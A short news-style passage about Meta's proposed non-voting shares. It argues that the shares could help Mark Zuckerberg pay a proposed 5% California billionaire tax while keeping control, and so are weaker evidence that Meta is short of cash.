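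The non-voting shares could also help Zuckerberg pay a proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, because he could sell some of his stake and keep control of Meta. Yildirim reports that he threatened to leave California over the tax, then agreed to stay for eight years. The new shares are therefore weaker evidence that Meta is short of cash than they first appear. Meta proposed similar stock about a decade ago, when it had plenty of cash, and later withdrew the plan.
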